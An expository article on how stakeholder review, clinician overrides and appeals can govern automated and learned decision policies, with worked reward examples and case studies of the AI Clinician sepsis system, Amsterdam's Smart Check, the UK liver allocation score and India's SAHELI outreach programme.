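# Human oversight, appeals and stakeholder review of automated decision policies in healthcare and public services

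## Automated decision policies and where people can intervene

An automated decision policy is a rule that takes in information about a person, selects an action, and repeats the process as that person's situation changes. Hospitals, health programmes and welfare agencies use or study such rules to set drug doses, choose whom a health worker phones, and decide how much home care someone receives. Officials and clinicians wrote some of these rules by hand. Others are learned policies, which a computer derives from past records by searching for the rule that scores best against a stated objective. Because one rule covers many people, a single mistake in it can recur thousands of times before anybody notices. Proposals for governing these systems therefore commonly let affected people review the objective, a professional override an action, and the person concerned contest a decision. Each of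 these people can change only the part of the policy they have access to.

### State, action, reward and return

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which series of actions earns the most reward. The *state* is the information about a case that the policy uses at a given step. The *action* is what the policy selects at that step, including doing nothing. The *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes, which determines which outcomes count and by how much. The *policy* maps states to actions. In the clinical examples in *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), the state holds demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests, the action might be a drug dose or a ventilator setting, and the reward might be a short-term change in a severity score or long-term survival.

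A learned policy aims at the highest *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The policy acts every four hours, and its reward is the number of points by which a severity score improves or worsens in that time. One possible course of treatment starts with a large volume of intravenous fluid, and the other starts with a small dose of vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels to raise blood pressure.

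| Step | Fluid first | Reward | Vasopressor first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure is low; give fluid; pressure recovers | +1 | Pressure is low; start the drug; little changes | 0 |
| 2 | Fluid collects in the lungs; give a diuretic | −1 | Pressure is steady; keep the dose | +1 |
| 3 | Kidneys begin to fail; give nothing more | −2 | Patient improves; lower the dose | +1 |

With γ at 0.9, the return is 1 − 0.9 − 1.62 = −1.52 for fluid first and 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for vasopressor first. A policy that maximises return therefore starts the vasopressor, although fluid has the higher reward at step 1. This ranking depends on γ, which somebody has to choose. If γ is below one third, fluid first has the higher return because the later damage counts for much less. *ClinSDT* (2026), a recent sepsis model, uses 0.99 for each four-hour step, so a reward that arrives a day later keeps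 about 94 per cent of its weight.

The conflict in the example also occurs in real treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed a sepsis system called the AI Clinician, observe that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which may harm the organs and reduce survival. They therefore rewarded the system for survival at 90 days instead of better readings within hours.

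Most methods also assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). This makes the mathematics tractable, but it requires the state to include everything relevant to the decision. If the record omits a patient's refusal of dialysis, or that a carer has just moved out, the policy cannot respond to it.

### How a sequence differs from a single prediction

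A decision policy determines what to do about a predicted risk, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital. More can go wrong with a policy than with a risk score, which only estimates that chance.

Each action changes the state from which the next one starts. For example, a patient may have fluid in the lungs at step 2 because of the action taken at step 1. A policy's mistake can therefore affect later steps, unlike a mistaken prediction that nobody acts on, which leaves the patient's condition unchanged. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that testing must therefore establish whether a policy remains accurate in the states patients reach after it has changed their treatment. The further the policy departs from past practice, the less evidence historical records can provide about those states.

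Effects also take time to appear. In an epidemic, infections are detected only after an incubation period and a testing delay, so some of the studies in the scoping review *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* gave their models between 7 and 30 days of history. A doctor who supervises a dosing policy has a similar difficulty. By the time a kidney fails, the patient may have had a dozen doses, with no single dose that the doctor clearly should have refused.

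Finally, withholding treatment is also a decision. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the sepsis results using only patients who received both fluid and vasopressors. The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, replied to these critics that excluding all other patients removes some of the hardest decisions in medicine, namely when to start a therapy and when to hold back.

The same dispute exposed a problem with how researchers score inaction. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' decisions. The scores came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The version used here gives weight to patients whose actual treatment agreed with the new policy. Patients who received no drugs were the healthiest, so a policy of giving none looked excellent. The developers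 replied that this effect could not explain their own policy's score, because their policy recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. That is a fair reply to the charge that the system had merely learned to do nothing, but it does not rule out subtler selection of the same kind.

### Treatment, outreach and allocation

Zhao sorts healthcare applications into clinical treatment, patient engagement, and running health systems. The same grouping works for public services if the last category includes allocating scarce benefits. Each category contains some systems that advise a person and others that act without human involvement.

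Treatment policies choose doses of fluid, insulin or chemotherapy, or the settings of a ventilator. Many only advise a clinician, but a closed-loop "artificial pancreas" measures a patient's glucose and adjusts the insulin without anyone approving each change. IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* raised the possibility of an AI that controls the pumps delivering fluids and drugs, with some form of human oversight. Zhao thinks the evidence should become more demanding as the action becomes more immediate and harder to reverse, so a system that controls a pump would need much stronger evidence than one that displays suggestions on a screen.

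Outreach policies choose whom to contact, when, and with what message. A phone app that prompts people to exercise sends each prompt without human review. Other policies, such as the one used in India's SAHELI programme for mothers, produce a list of people for health workers to call, but the workers may have little occasion to ask who is missing from it. The reward in outreach policies is often a short-term behaviour, and Zhao cautions that improving that behaviour may not improve lasting health. It is also hard to tell why a person stops responding, since they may have tired of the messages.

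Allocation policies distribute appointments, beds, ambulances, inspections or hours of care. They differ from other automated decision policies because people compete for the same capacity, so a visit for one person delays a visit for another. Research on learned allocation policies is small but growing, according to *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Thailand. A ranking is advice if a caseworker may depart from it, but a calculation that fixes an entitlement is a decision even if an official typed in the answers, as with Australia's aged-care assessment tool. Zhao notes that repeated denial of service can add up to inequity across a population, though any one refusal may look minor.

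The distinction between advising and deciding is less clear in practice than on paper. Clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore software recommendations, so the care a patient receives depends on both the software and the clinicians' habits. Even clinicians who have the formal right to decide can come to agree with the software out of habit.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the usual reference point for learned treatment policies. This research system, first published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from an anonymised Boston database covering 2001 to 2012. They divided each patient's record into four-hour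 blocks and used clustering to assign each block to one of 750 states, each a group of patients with similar measurements. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that an algorithm called policy iteration then worked out which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor would most reduce mortality in each state.

The developers limited the choice to actions that doctors took relatively often. This limit was real but loose. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of clinicians had taken the recommended action, but in the other 237, at most 5 per cent had.

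The four-hour block is another weak point. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called it "quite coarse", a compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) gives more cause for concern. When real insulin records from intensive care were sorted into blocks, the dose seemed to come before the glucose reading that prompted it in over 70 per cent of the pairs examined. The researchers then trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician from whose decisions they had learned, while off-policy evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. The experiment is a reason to distrust the blocks, but the size of any harm in sepsis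 remains unknown, because the study concerned insulin and its algorithms, unlike the AI Clinician, do not estimate how patients move between states.

In 2019 the developers described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Two follow-up studies at Imperial College London were meant to bring it closer. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* began with "shadow mode", in which the software produces recommendations that the doctors on duty do not see. Its registry entry still has the status "enrolling" and includes the team's estimate, based on past records, that the system could cut sepsis deaths by 10 per cent in relative terms. *AI Clinician XP2* was to test the software at the bedside in four intensive care units, in preparation for a randomised trial. The university planned to finish that study in June 2023 and last updated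 the entry in February of that year. One copy of the entry now gives the status as "not yet enrolling" and another as "unknown". The entries are too old to show whether the bedside test took place, but they contain no sign of routine use.

According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors would record whether the suggested dose would make them change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. A doctor could well answer no to both, and so allow a machine to give a dose that had not persuaded them to change their own prescription.

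By late 2026 the AI Clinician is used mainly as a benchmark. *ClinSDT* still follows its patient selection procedure and four-hour blocks, but rewards a change in a severity score instead of survival. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) write in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that systems for these treatment decisions "currently face steep barriers to implementation in practice". In critical care more broadly, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 articles published up to March 2022 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*. All 36 relied on retrospective data and reported that the learned policy outperformed the clinicians. Frost and colleagues examined 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that had learned policies from past records, and found three that had tested the result in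 a prospective human trial.

### Hand-written rules and one-off scores

Most of the public-sector systems for which there is evidence about overrides and appeals either apply rules that people wrote, such as a formula that converts answers on an assessment form into a budget, or produce a one-off risk score for an official to consult. Neither kind is a learned policy, though the categories can overlap. The sepsis adviser that Sivaraman and colleagues tested finds the 100 most similar patient records, compares death rates under each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. A hospital that consulted it every four hours would be following a sequential policy, even though the calculation doesn't add up rewards over time.

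Much of what is true of these systems also applies to learned policies, mainly where people are involved. An official with a long queue and a number on the screen is in much the same position whether a committee or an algorithm produced the number. Either way, a claimant has to find out about the decision, understand it, and respond before a deadline. Missing facts and poor proxies cause problems in both kinds of system. Zhao gives the example of widely used risk scores that encoded racial disparities by using the cost of past care as a proxy.

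Errors are harder to trace and repair in a learned policy than in a rule-based one. Someone who contests a rule-based decision can, in principle, point to the clause that produced it, and the people who wrote the rules can amend that clause without changing the rest. In a learned policy, a bad action may stem from the reward function, a gap in the records, or a wrong estimate of what happens next. Correcting the reward function can also change actions in states that nobody complained about.

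Learned policies can also reinforce their own results. Zhao explains that if a group receives fewer resources, the records show less benefit for that group, which can then justify giving it less again. A fixed formula may treat the same group just as badly for years, but it does not update itself from those records. For these reasons, the overturn rate in a rule-based scheme (the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal) is a poor predictor of the rate under a learned policy. Findings about how officials behave when given a recommendation probably apply better to learned policies.

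### Before, during and after a decision

Stakeholder review happens before developers compute the policy. Patients, claimants or staff examine the reward function and have some power to change it. A change at this stage applies to every later case. Zhao asks developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count, and which safety rules must never be broken. In the sepsis example, reviewers might object that a severity score ignores whether patients can live independently afterwards. They cannot know that a particular patient, months later, will have a heart condition that the record omits.

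The doctor at the bedside knows about that patient's heart and can override the policy by refusing the fluid. But the doctor sees the recommended dose, not the objective behind it. If the reward function gives too little weight to kidney damage, each dose may seem defensible by itself, leaving no single action to reject. Overrides also don't repair the policy unless someone collects them and acts on the pattern.

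An appeal comes after the decision and brings in the affected person, who may know facts that neither the designers nor the official had. It can restore hours of home care but cannot undo a dose already given. The person must also know there is something to contest, and people are rarely notified when no action is taken. For example, a mother whom an outreach policy never selects for a call has no notice to appeal against. Even a successful appeal may correct one case and leave the rule in place for everyone who did not complain.

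How much each safeguard can do therefore depends on the use. For drug doses, the override matters most because harm can follow within hours. For automatic messages, no professional looks at the individual action, so the main safeguard is the review of the reward function. Decisions about home care last for months and usually arrive in writing, so an appeal can still change the care a person receives. If the budget is capped, though, extra hours for one successful appellant may reduce someone else's care. A single appeal cannot settle whose need should come first, because that is a question about the policy's objective.

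## How stakeholders review what a policy is rewarded for

Stakeholder reviews examine many questions that are not technical, such as whether to count deaths in intensive care or deaths within 90 days, which depends on what matters to patients. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) states that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy". It proposes that developers keep a public Reward Report that records what a system optimises and why, so that regulators and civil society groups can examine it.

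*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a detailed template. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, its goal, its relations with people and institutions, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. The worked examples are Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller. None comes from a hospital or a benefits agency, so they offer no evidence about how well the template works there. Its questions still apply to such systems, and they follow the order a review would take.

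### Who takes part

In the template, developers name the stakeholders, meaning everyone beyond the designer whose interests the design or its use affects, and say what role these people will have in later versions of the report. Developers also state whose interests they intend to leave out, which is useful because others can then dispute that decision. Under "recourse", they state whether stakeholders or users can contest the system's decisions, and through what process. The BlenderBot example adds the questions of who has a say in the specification and who can veto public operation.

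A review of a sepsis policy should include former patients, bedside nurses and the doctors who prescribe. It should also include relatives of people who died, because the former patients are all survivors. A review of an allocation policy needs people whom the current rule has passed over, who are harder to find because the agency may have had no contact with them.

A weakness of the template at this step is that the developers fill it in. They could list patients as stakeholders, give them no role, and still complete every field.

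### What reviewers see

Under "reward details" in the template, developers explain how they built the reward function, whether it uses a well-defined measure, and how they scaled several terms into one score. They also list "oversight metrics", measures they left out of the reward but still need to watch, such as differences between demographic groups. Zhao proposes a similar record for healthcare, called an evidence card, that would list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, along with all constraints.

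Reviewers should examine proxy outcomes most closely. These are convenient measures that stand in for the result people care about. If a hospital rewards a policy for short stays, the policy can score well by sending patients home too early. A policy rewarded for adherence gets credit even when patients take medicine that does not help them. Zhao therefore asks developers to present evidence linking a proxy to patient benefit. A ward nurse or a patient may spot a misleading proxy sooner than a developer.

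Even survival can be defined in different ways. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, built comparison rewards that gave a policy 100 points if a patient left intensive care alive and subtracted 100 if the patient died there. They rejected 90-day survival, the AI Clinician's measure, because they thought a policy should be judged only on what it controls. Penalising it for deaths long after discharge, they argued, might make discharging a stable patient look like a mistake. The argument is sensible, but under their definition a patient who leaves intensive care and dies the next day counts as a success. Relatives might well object to that, but they would not learn of it from a technical description that calls the reward "survival".

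### Why weights are not enough

Most reward functions combine several outcomes, each with its own weight. In a hypothetical case, a strong dose gives a patient a 0.90 chance of survival and a 0.30 chance of serious side effects. A mild dose gives chances of 0.85 and 0.10. If survival adds 1 to the reward and a serious side effect subtracts w, the expected reward is 0.90 − 0.30w for the strong dose and 0.85 − 0.10w for the mild dose.

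| Side-effect weight (w) | Strong dose | Mild dose | Policy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Strong |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.83 | Strong |
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.825 | Either |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Mild |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Mild |

The choice of dose changes at a weight of 0.25, where the strong dose's survival advantage (0.05) equals its extra side effects multiplied by the weight (0.20w). Among 100 such patients, the strong dose saves five more lives and causes 20 more serious side effects, so four serious side effects count as much as one death at this weight.

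Reviewers who see only the weights cannot tell which changes matter. For patients in this state, raising w from 0.20 to 0.30 changes every dose, but raising it from 0.30 to 1.00 changes none. The weight at which the dose changes also differs between patients. If the strong dose gave another group a 0.94 chance of survival, with all the other figures the same, their dose would change at 0.45. At a weight of 0.30, the first group would then get the mild dose and the second group the strong one.

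A panel should therefore see which patients would receive which dose at several weights, with the expected deaths and side effects for each. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao recommends showing a Pareto frontier, the set of policies where no outcome can improve without another getting worse. In the example, both doses are on the frontier, so the panel can choose between five lives and 20 side effects without thinking in weights.

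### How much the reward changes sepsis policies

A learned policy makes many decisions in a row, so the effect of a reward is harder to predict than in the two-dose example. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested this with the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. They trained one version of a policy on a short-term reward, the hourly change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. They trained other versions on long-term rewards that combined survival time with an organ-failure score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions.

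Every long-term reward led to more frequent high fluid doses than the short-term reward did. In one setting, the policy chose the maximum fluid dose 40 per cent of the time. This would surprise many reviewers, since long-term survival sounds like the more careful objective.

Some of the difference may be due to chance, because policies with long-term rewards varied more when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The researchers also used a different rule to select the final policy for those rewards. They compared the policies' recommendations and did not measure patient outcomes, so the study cannot show which reward was best. It does show that a panel cannot tell from a description of the objective which treatment a policy will recommend.

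A policy's behavior depends on more than its reward. When Lu and colleagues kept the short-term reward but removed past treatments from the state, recommended vasopressor doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluid doses by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. A panel that approved the reward before training would therefore also need to review the trained policy.

A more recent study, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), changed only the reward and kept the algorithm and its settings fixed. It used 25,370 intensive-care stays to compare rewards based on survival alone, on organ failure and blood lactate, on a vital-signs warning score, and on judgements that a language model extracted from discharge summaries. It then examined whether patients did worse the further their doctors' treatment departed from the policy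 learned from each reward.

Results for deaths were nearly the same under the survival, organ-failure and discharge-summary rewards, but results for recovery and treatment differed. Patients whose care was closer to the discharge-summary policy had more days without organ support, came out of shock sooner and received less fluid and vasopressor. These links were stronger than those for the other policies. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

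These are associations, and the one with treatment is partly a result of the method. If a policy recommends small doses, patients who received large doses were treated very differently from its recommendations, and they also tend to be the sickest. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards. The study provides stronger evidence that policies can look alike on mortality but differ on other outcomes than it does that any one reward is best.

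Off-policy evaluation cannot be used to choose the reward. Tan and colleagues point out that it scores a policy by a given reward, so scores based on different rewards are not comparable. Someone has to decide which outcomes matter before the calculation can begin.

Researchers often choose reward weights with little explanation. Xu and colleagues describe the choice in clinical studies as largely ad hoc, and note that the final reward for survival is often so large that it outweighs everything else. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning and want researchers to publish and benchmark it as work in its own right. Zhao's advice is more immediately useful to a review panel. If small changes in the reward produce very different policies, Zhao advises developers to treat this as a problem with their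 specification, not to pick the version that scores highest.

### What reviewers can change

Reviewers may want to add an outcome, adjust a weight, count results over a longer period, or remove a piece of information from the state. They may also want to forbid an action, such as giving a drug to a patient known to be severely allergic to it. It matters whether developers build this ban into the policy as a large penalty or as a constraint.

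With a penalty, the policy still takes a forbidden action when the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a severe reaction carries a 10-point penalty, survival is worth 1 point, and the policy estimates a 1 per cent chance of a reaction. The expected penalty is 0.10, so if the drug adds 0.12 to the chance of survival, the policy gives the drug. Doubling the penalty would prevent this, but the policy would still give the drug to a patient with the same expected benefit and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reaction. Discounting also weakens penalties for delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each four-hour step, a 10-point penalty that arrives 30 days later counts for about 1.6 points.

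When a constraint excludes an action, the software removes it from the list before the policy compares returns, so no expected benefit can bring it back. Zhao therefore warns against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. Some methods described as "constrained" limit only the average harm, for instance to one severe reaction per thousand patients, whereas an absolute exclusion has to apply to each action. Zhao notes that an average limit may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe.

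A constraint against giving patients drugs they are allergic to works only if their records include the allergy. Reviewers should reserve constraints for actions that are never acceptable, because a long list of prohibitions may leave some patients with no permitted treatment.

Some reviewers will object to the system itself. A person who thinks an agency should not score benefit claimants at all cannot express that view by adjusting a weight. Unless the panel can recommend stopping the project, reviewers have no way to raise their most serious objection.

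### When to review again

A policy that was acceptable at launch may become unacceptable as patients, staff and medical practice change, or as developers retrain it on new data. Canada's government requires a risk assessment when it buys such systems, according to Gilbert and colleagues, but an assessment made before launch cannot record effects that appear later.

The Reward Reports template includes a regular review date and "update triggers", events that bring the review forward. A trigger could be a safety measure crossing a set threshold, or a request from a stakeholder group with the power to demand an audit. Stakeholder requests are especially valuable because patients or claimants may notice a harm that developers didn't think to measure. A changelog then records each change, its date and the reason for it.

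### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A panel objected to the whole of Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) project. Smart Check was a one-off risk score, not a sequential decision policy. The City of Amsterdam trained it on historical data to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, using 15 data points, and an employee then checked the result. The model looked for features shared by past applications that needed investigation, so if officials had investigated some groups too readily, it could learn to flag those groups too readily as well.

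According to its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city consulted its *Participatieraad*, a council of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives that advised on work and benefits. At the end of 2021, the development team showed the members the model's purpose, data and parameters, an analysis of its bias, and how it would change officials' work. The members asked questions and then took time to deliberate.

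In March 2022 they advised the city to stop. They argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. They also objected more generally to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The team continued, but removed variables that might discriminate and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It then ran a pilot from April to August 2023. The evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. However, Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. Removing a variable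 such as year of birth does not remove a bias that other data carry indirectly.

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the team had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. Alderman Groot Wassink halted development that month because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The review had changed the model's inputs in 2022, but the project continued for another 20 months. The members' concern about discrimination decided the outcome only after a pilot had failed to dispel it.

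### The UK liver allocation score

The criteria for allocating donor livers in the UK have had a longer series of reviews. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, began offering livers to named patients across the country according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Staff calculate the score with statistical models of survival, so the policy is not learned by reinforcement learning. But the rule runs again for each donated liver, and the score serves much the same purpose as a reward function. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from each transplant and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

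In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded jointly to a five-year review of the scheme, and 103 people signed in support. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but objected that the score counts only the first five years of survival after a transplant, which understates the benefit to younger people.

In a hypothetical example, a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 years with. The transplant would add 37 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older one. If survival stops counting after five years, the gains become two years and four years, and the older patient gets the liver. The designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data when they built the score.

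The organisations also complained that the score had unclear weights and left out quality of life. Some patients had waited for years, too ill to work, and a few reported suicidal thoughts. A score that measures only survival gives no priority to relieving that suffering.

Earlier reviews had already changed the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant recorded that a monitoring committee raised concerns in 2020 about how many livers the scheme was offering to people with liver cancer, and an adjustment followed. Five years later the patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked. The models for patients without cancer had also included whether the person was already in hospital. In May 2023, after two committees had discussed this factor, staff set it to zero. It was statistically significant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, but the committees could still remove it because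 a factor that helps predict survival should not necessarily affect who gets a liver.

The five-year review produced larger proposals. According to PSC Support, NHS Blood and Transplant presented a draft to charities, patients and families at two webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, issued six days later, endorsed recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life, introduce an appeals process, and provide a tool for calculating scores. These match much of what the patient organisations had requested, but their submission may not have been decisive, since a 2024 modelling study they quoted had also found that the score favoured older patients.

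PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its members would gain if the score gave more weight to younger patients, but because the number of livers is fixed, other patients would then wait longer. A fair review needs input from those patients too, including people whose disease has no organised charity.

PSC Support complained that adjustments agreed under the existing scheme had still not been implemented after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) announced in December that the review was complete and would move to implementation. It also reported that every advisory group for solid organs now had patient partners and needed them for a quorum. This gives patients a regular place in discussions of the criteria, but does not give them a veto.

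### Does review legitimise decisions already taken?

Both cases lend some support to the common objection that agencies use review to make a settled decision look legitimate. Amsterdam showed its council a model the team had already built. The council advised the city to stop, but the team continued, and the city later credited citizen participation with a "crucial role" in development. In the UK, the charities made their submission seven years after the liver scheme began, when the score had already determined who received many of the organs.

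Review did change both systems. Amsterdam removed variables, and the UK committees removed a factor from the score. The Amsterdam council's advice also recorded the risk of discrimination before the pilot, which made an inconclusive bias analysis harder to dismiss afterwards. Without review, developers would have made the same value judgements on their own, and outsiders would have been less likely to find out what they were.

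Stakeholder review is not always for show, but it can be when an agency picks the participants, shows them a finished product and is free to ignore them. Panels have more influence if they meet before the developers build the policy, see the trained version before launch, and can advise against the project. The agency should also publish its answer to each objection. The UK patient organisations asked for part of this when they called on the review committee to publish the results of its consultation. If an agency can show neither a change that the reviewers caused nor its reasons for refusing one, its review was for show.

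## Turning stakeholder judgements into a reward function

A panel may agree that a sepsis policy should reward recovery as well as survival, but developers still need a numerical reward for each. Few patients or nurses could supply one. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate rewards from judgements that people find easier to make, such as which of two outcomes is better, how much side effects bother them, or which group needs more help. Much of the evidence comes from SAHELI, the outreach programme for mothers in India, which used a learned policy to serve more than 350,000 women.

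### Choosing between pairs

One method starts from choices between two outcomes, two patients or two whole courses of treatment. Developers usually analyse the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each option has a hidden score, R, and that people choose option i over option j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose 75 of 100 reviewers prefer treatment course A to course B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The gap between A and B is ln(75/25), or 1.10, and the gap between B and C is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If C scores 0, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.50. The model predicts that 82 per cent of reviewers would choose A over C.

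If only half of them do, no set of scores can fit all three results, and the compromise scores will misstate some of the choices. The model also cannot distinguish mild preferences from deep disagreement. A 75 per cent result could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that a quarter of the reviewers are certain A is wrong.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used this model in an early study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A kidney exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. The researchers asked members of the public to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They then used the resulting scores to break ties between sets of matches that allowed equally many transplants. The method reproduces respondents' preferences, including one against people who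 drink.

A sequential policy needs a reward at every step, so developers treat the score of a whole treatment course as the sum of its step rewards. They then train a neural network to assign step rewards whose sums reproduce the choices made between pairs of courses. Tan and colleagues built their discharge-summary reward for sepsis this way. A language model read the summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring course in each pair counted as preferred. Three clinicians also scored 150 summaries. The language model's agreement with them was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 among the clinicians themselves.

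The clinicians also had to use this scale, so that agreement does not validate it. A death after rapid or possibly preventable decline scores 1, while a death after a long, largely irreversible illness with organ failure scores 2. This may make sense as a judgement of medical care, but some families would prefer the quicker death.

The reward can also treat a large dose as a cause of illness when it is only a sign of it, because the sickest patients tend to receive the largest doses. Tan and colleagues found that their reward gave lower scores to high doses for less severely ill patients, which they considered clinically plausible. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if doctors had given more drugs to patients who were about to deteriorate.

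### Weights for individual patients

Pooled scores apply the same trade-off to everyone, which works badly for some treatments. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of epilepsy drugs, which can prevent seizures but cause drowsiness. A student in a city might choose to stay alert even if it means not driving, then change their mind after moving to the suburbs.

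APP-RL takes a questionnaire from each patient at each stage of treatment. A statistical model treats the answers as signs of a hidden preference, H, and converts it to a weight between 0 and 1, written Φ(H). An H of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an H of 1 gives 0.84. The value of a treatment to that patient is

U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

where F is efficacy and S is the side-effect score, with higher numbers better for both. In a hypothetical case, drug A scores 0.8 for efficacy and 0.3 for side effects, and drug B scores 0.5 and 0.7. A patient with a weight of 0.84 gets 0.72 from A and 0.53 from B. A patient with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.55 from A and 0.60 from B. The comparison means something only if the two scores are on comparable scales.

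The method produces a decision tree for each stage, building the last tree first so that earlier choices take later ones into account. With 1,000 simulated patients and two treatments, it found the best treatment for 97 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for an older method. With two stages and three treatments at each, it found the best sequence for 82 to 94 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because Zhong and Wang generated the questionnaire answers from the same kind of model that APP-RL assumes, and real patients' answers may not fit that model as well.

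A more serious weakness is that the trees sort patients by their characteristics, not their preferences. The weights affect which treatment looks best on average within a branch, but every patient in that branch gets the same treatment, whether they care more about driving or thinking clearly. The single-stage simulations could not reveal this problem because the best treatment in them depended only on patient characteristics. Letting the tree split on the preference weight would be an obvious improvement.

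### How SAHELI chose whom to call

APP-RL can give each patient a different weight because giving one patient a drug does not leave less for another. Phone calls from health workers, however, are scarce. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers through a programme called mMitra. About 22 per cent of them drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are thousands of women and time for only a few hundred calls a week.

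The project began in 2020. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes its first step, a pilot in which health workers called women who a model predicted would listen little. The model did not predict whether a call would help, so the researchers used the pilot data to build a policy that estimates the effect of calling.

The policy is a *restless multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler with few coins has to choose which arms to pull. In SAHELI, each woman is an arm and each call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's listening can change even if nobody phones her.

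*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a woman's state as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" otherwise. The reward is 1 for an engaging week and 0 for any other. For each woman, the software calculates a *Whittle index*, which is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. A high index means a call is worth a lot. Each week, the women with the highest indices go on the health workers' list.

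Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 85 to 90 per cent, another's from 30 to 60, and a third's from 5 to 10. A policy that counted only that week would call the second woman. The real index also counts later weeks, but the reward still favours the women whose listening will change most, who are not necessarily those who most need the information.

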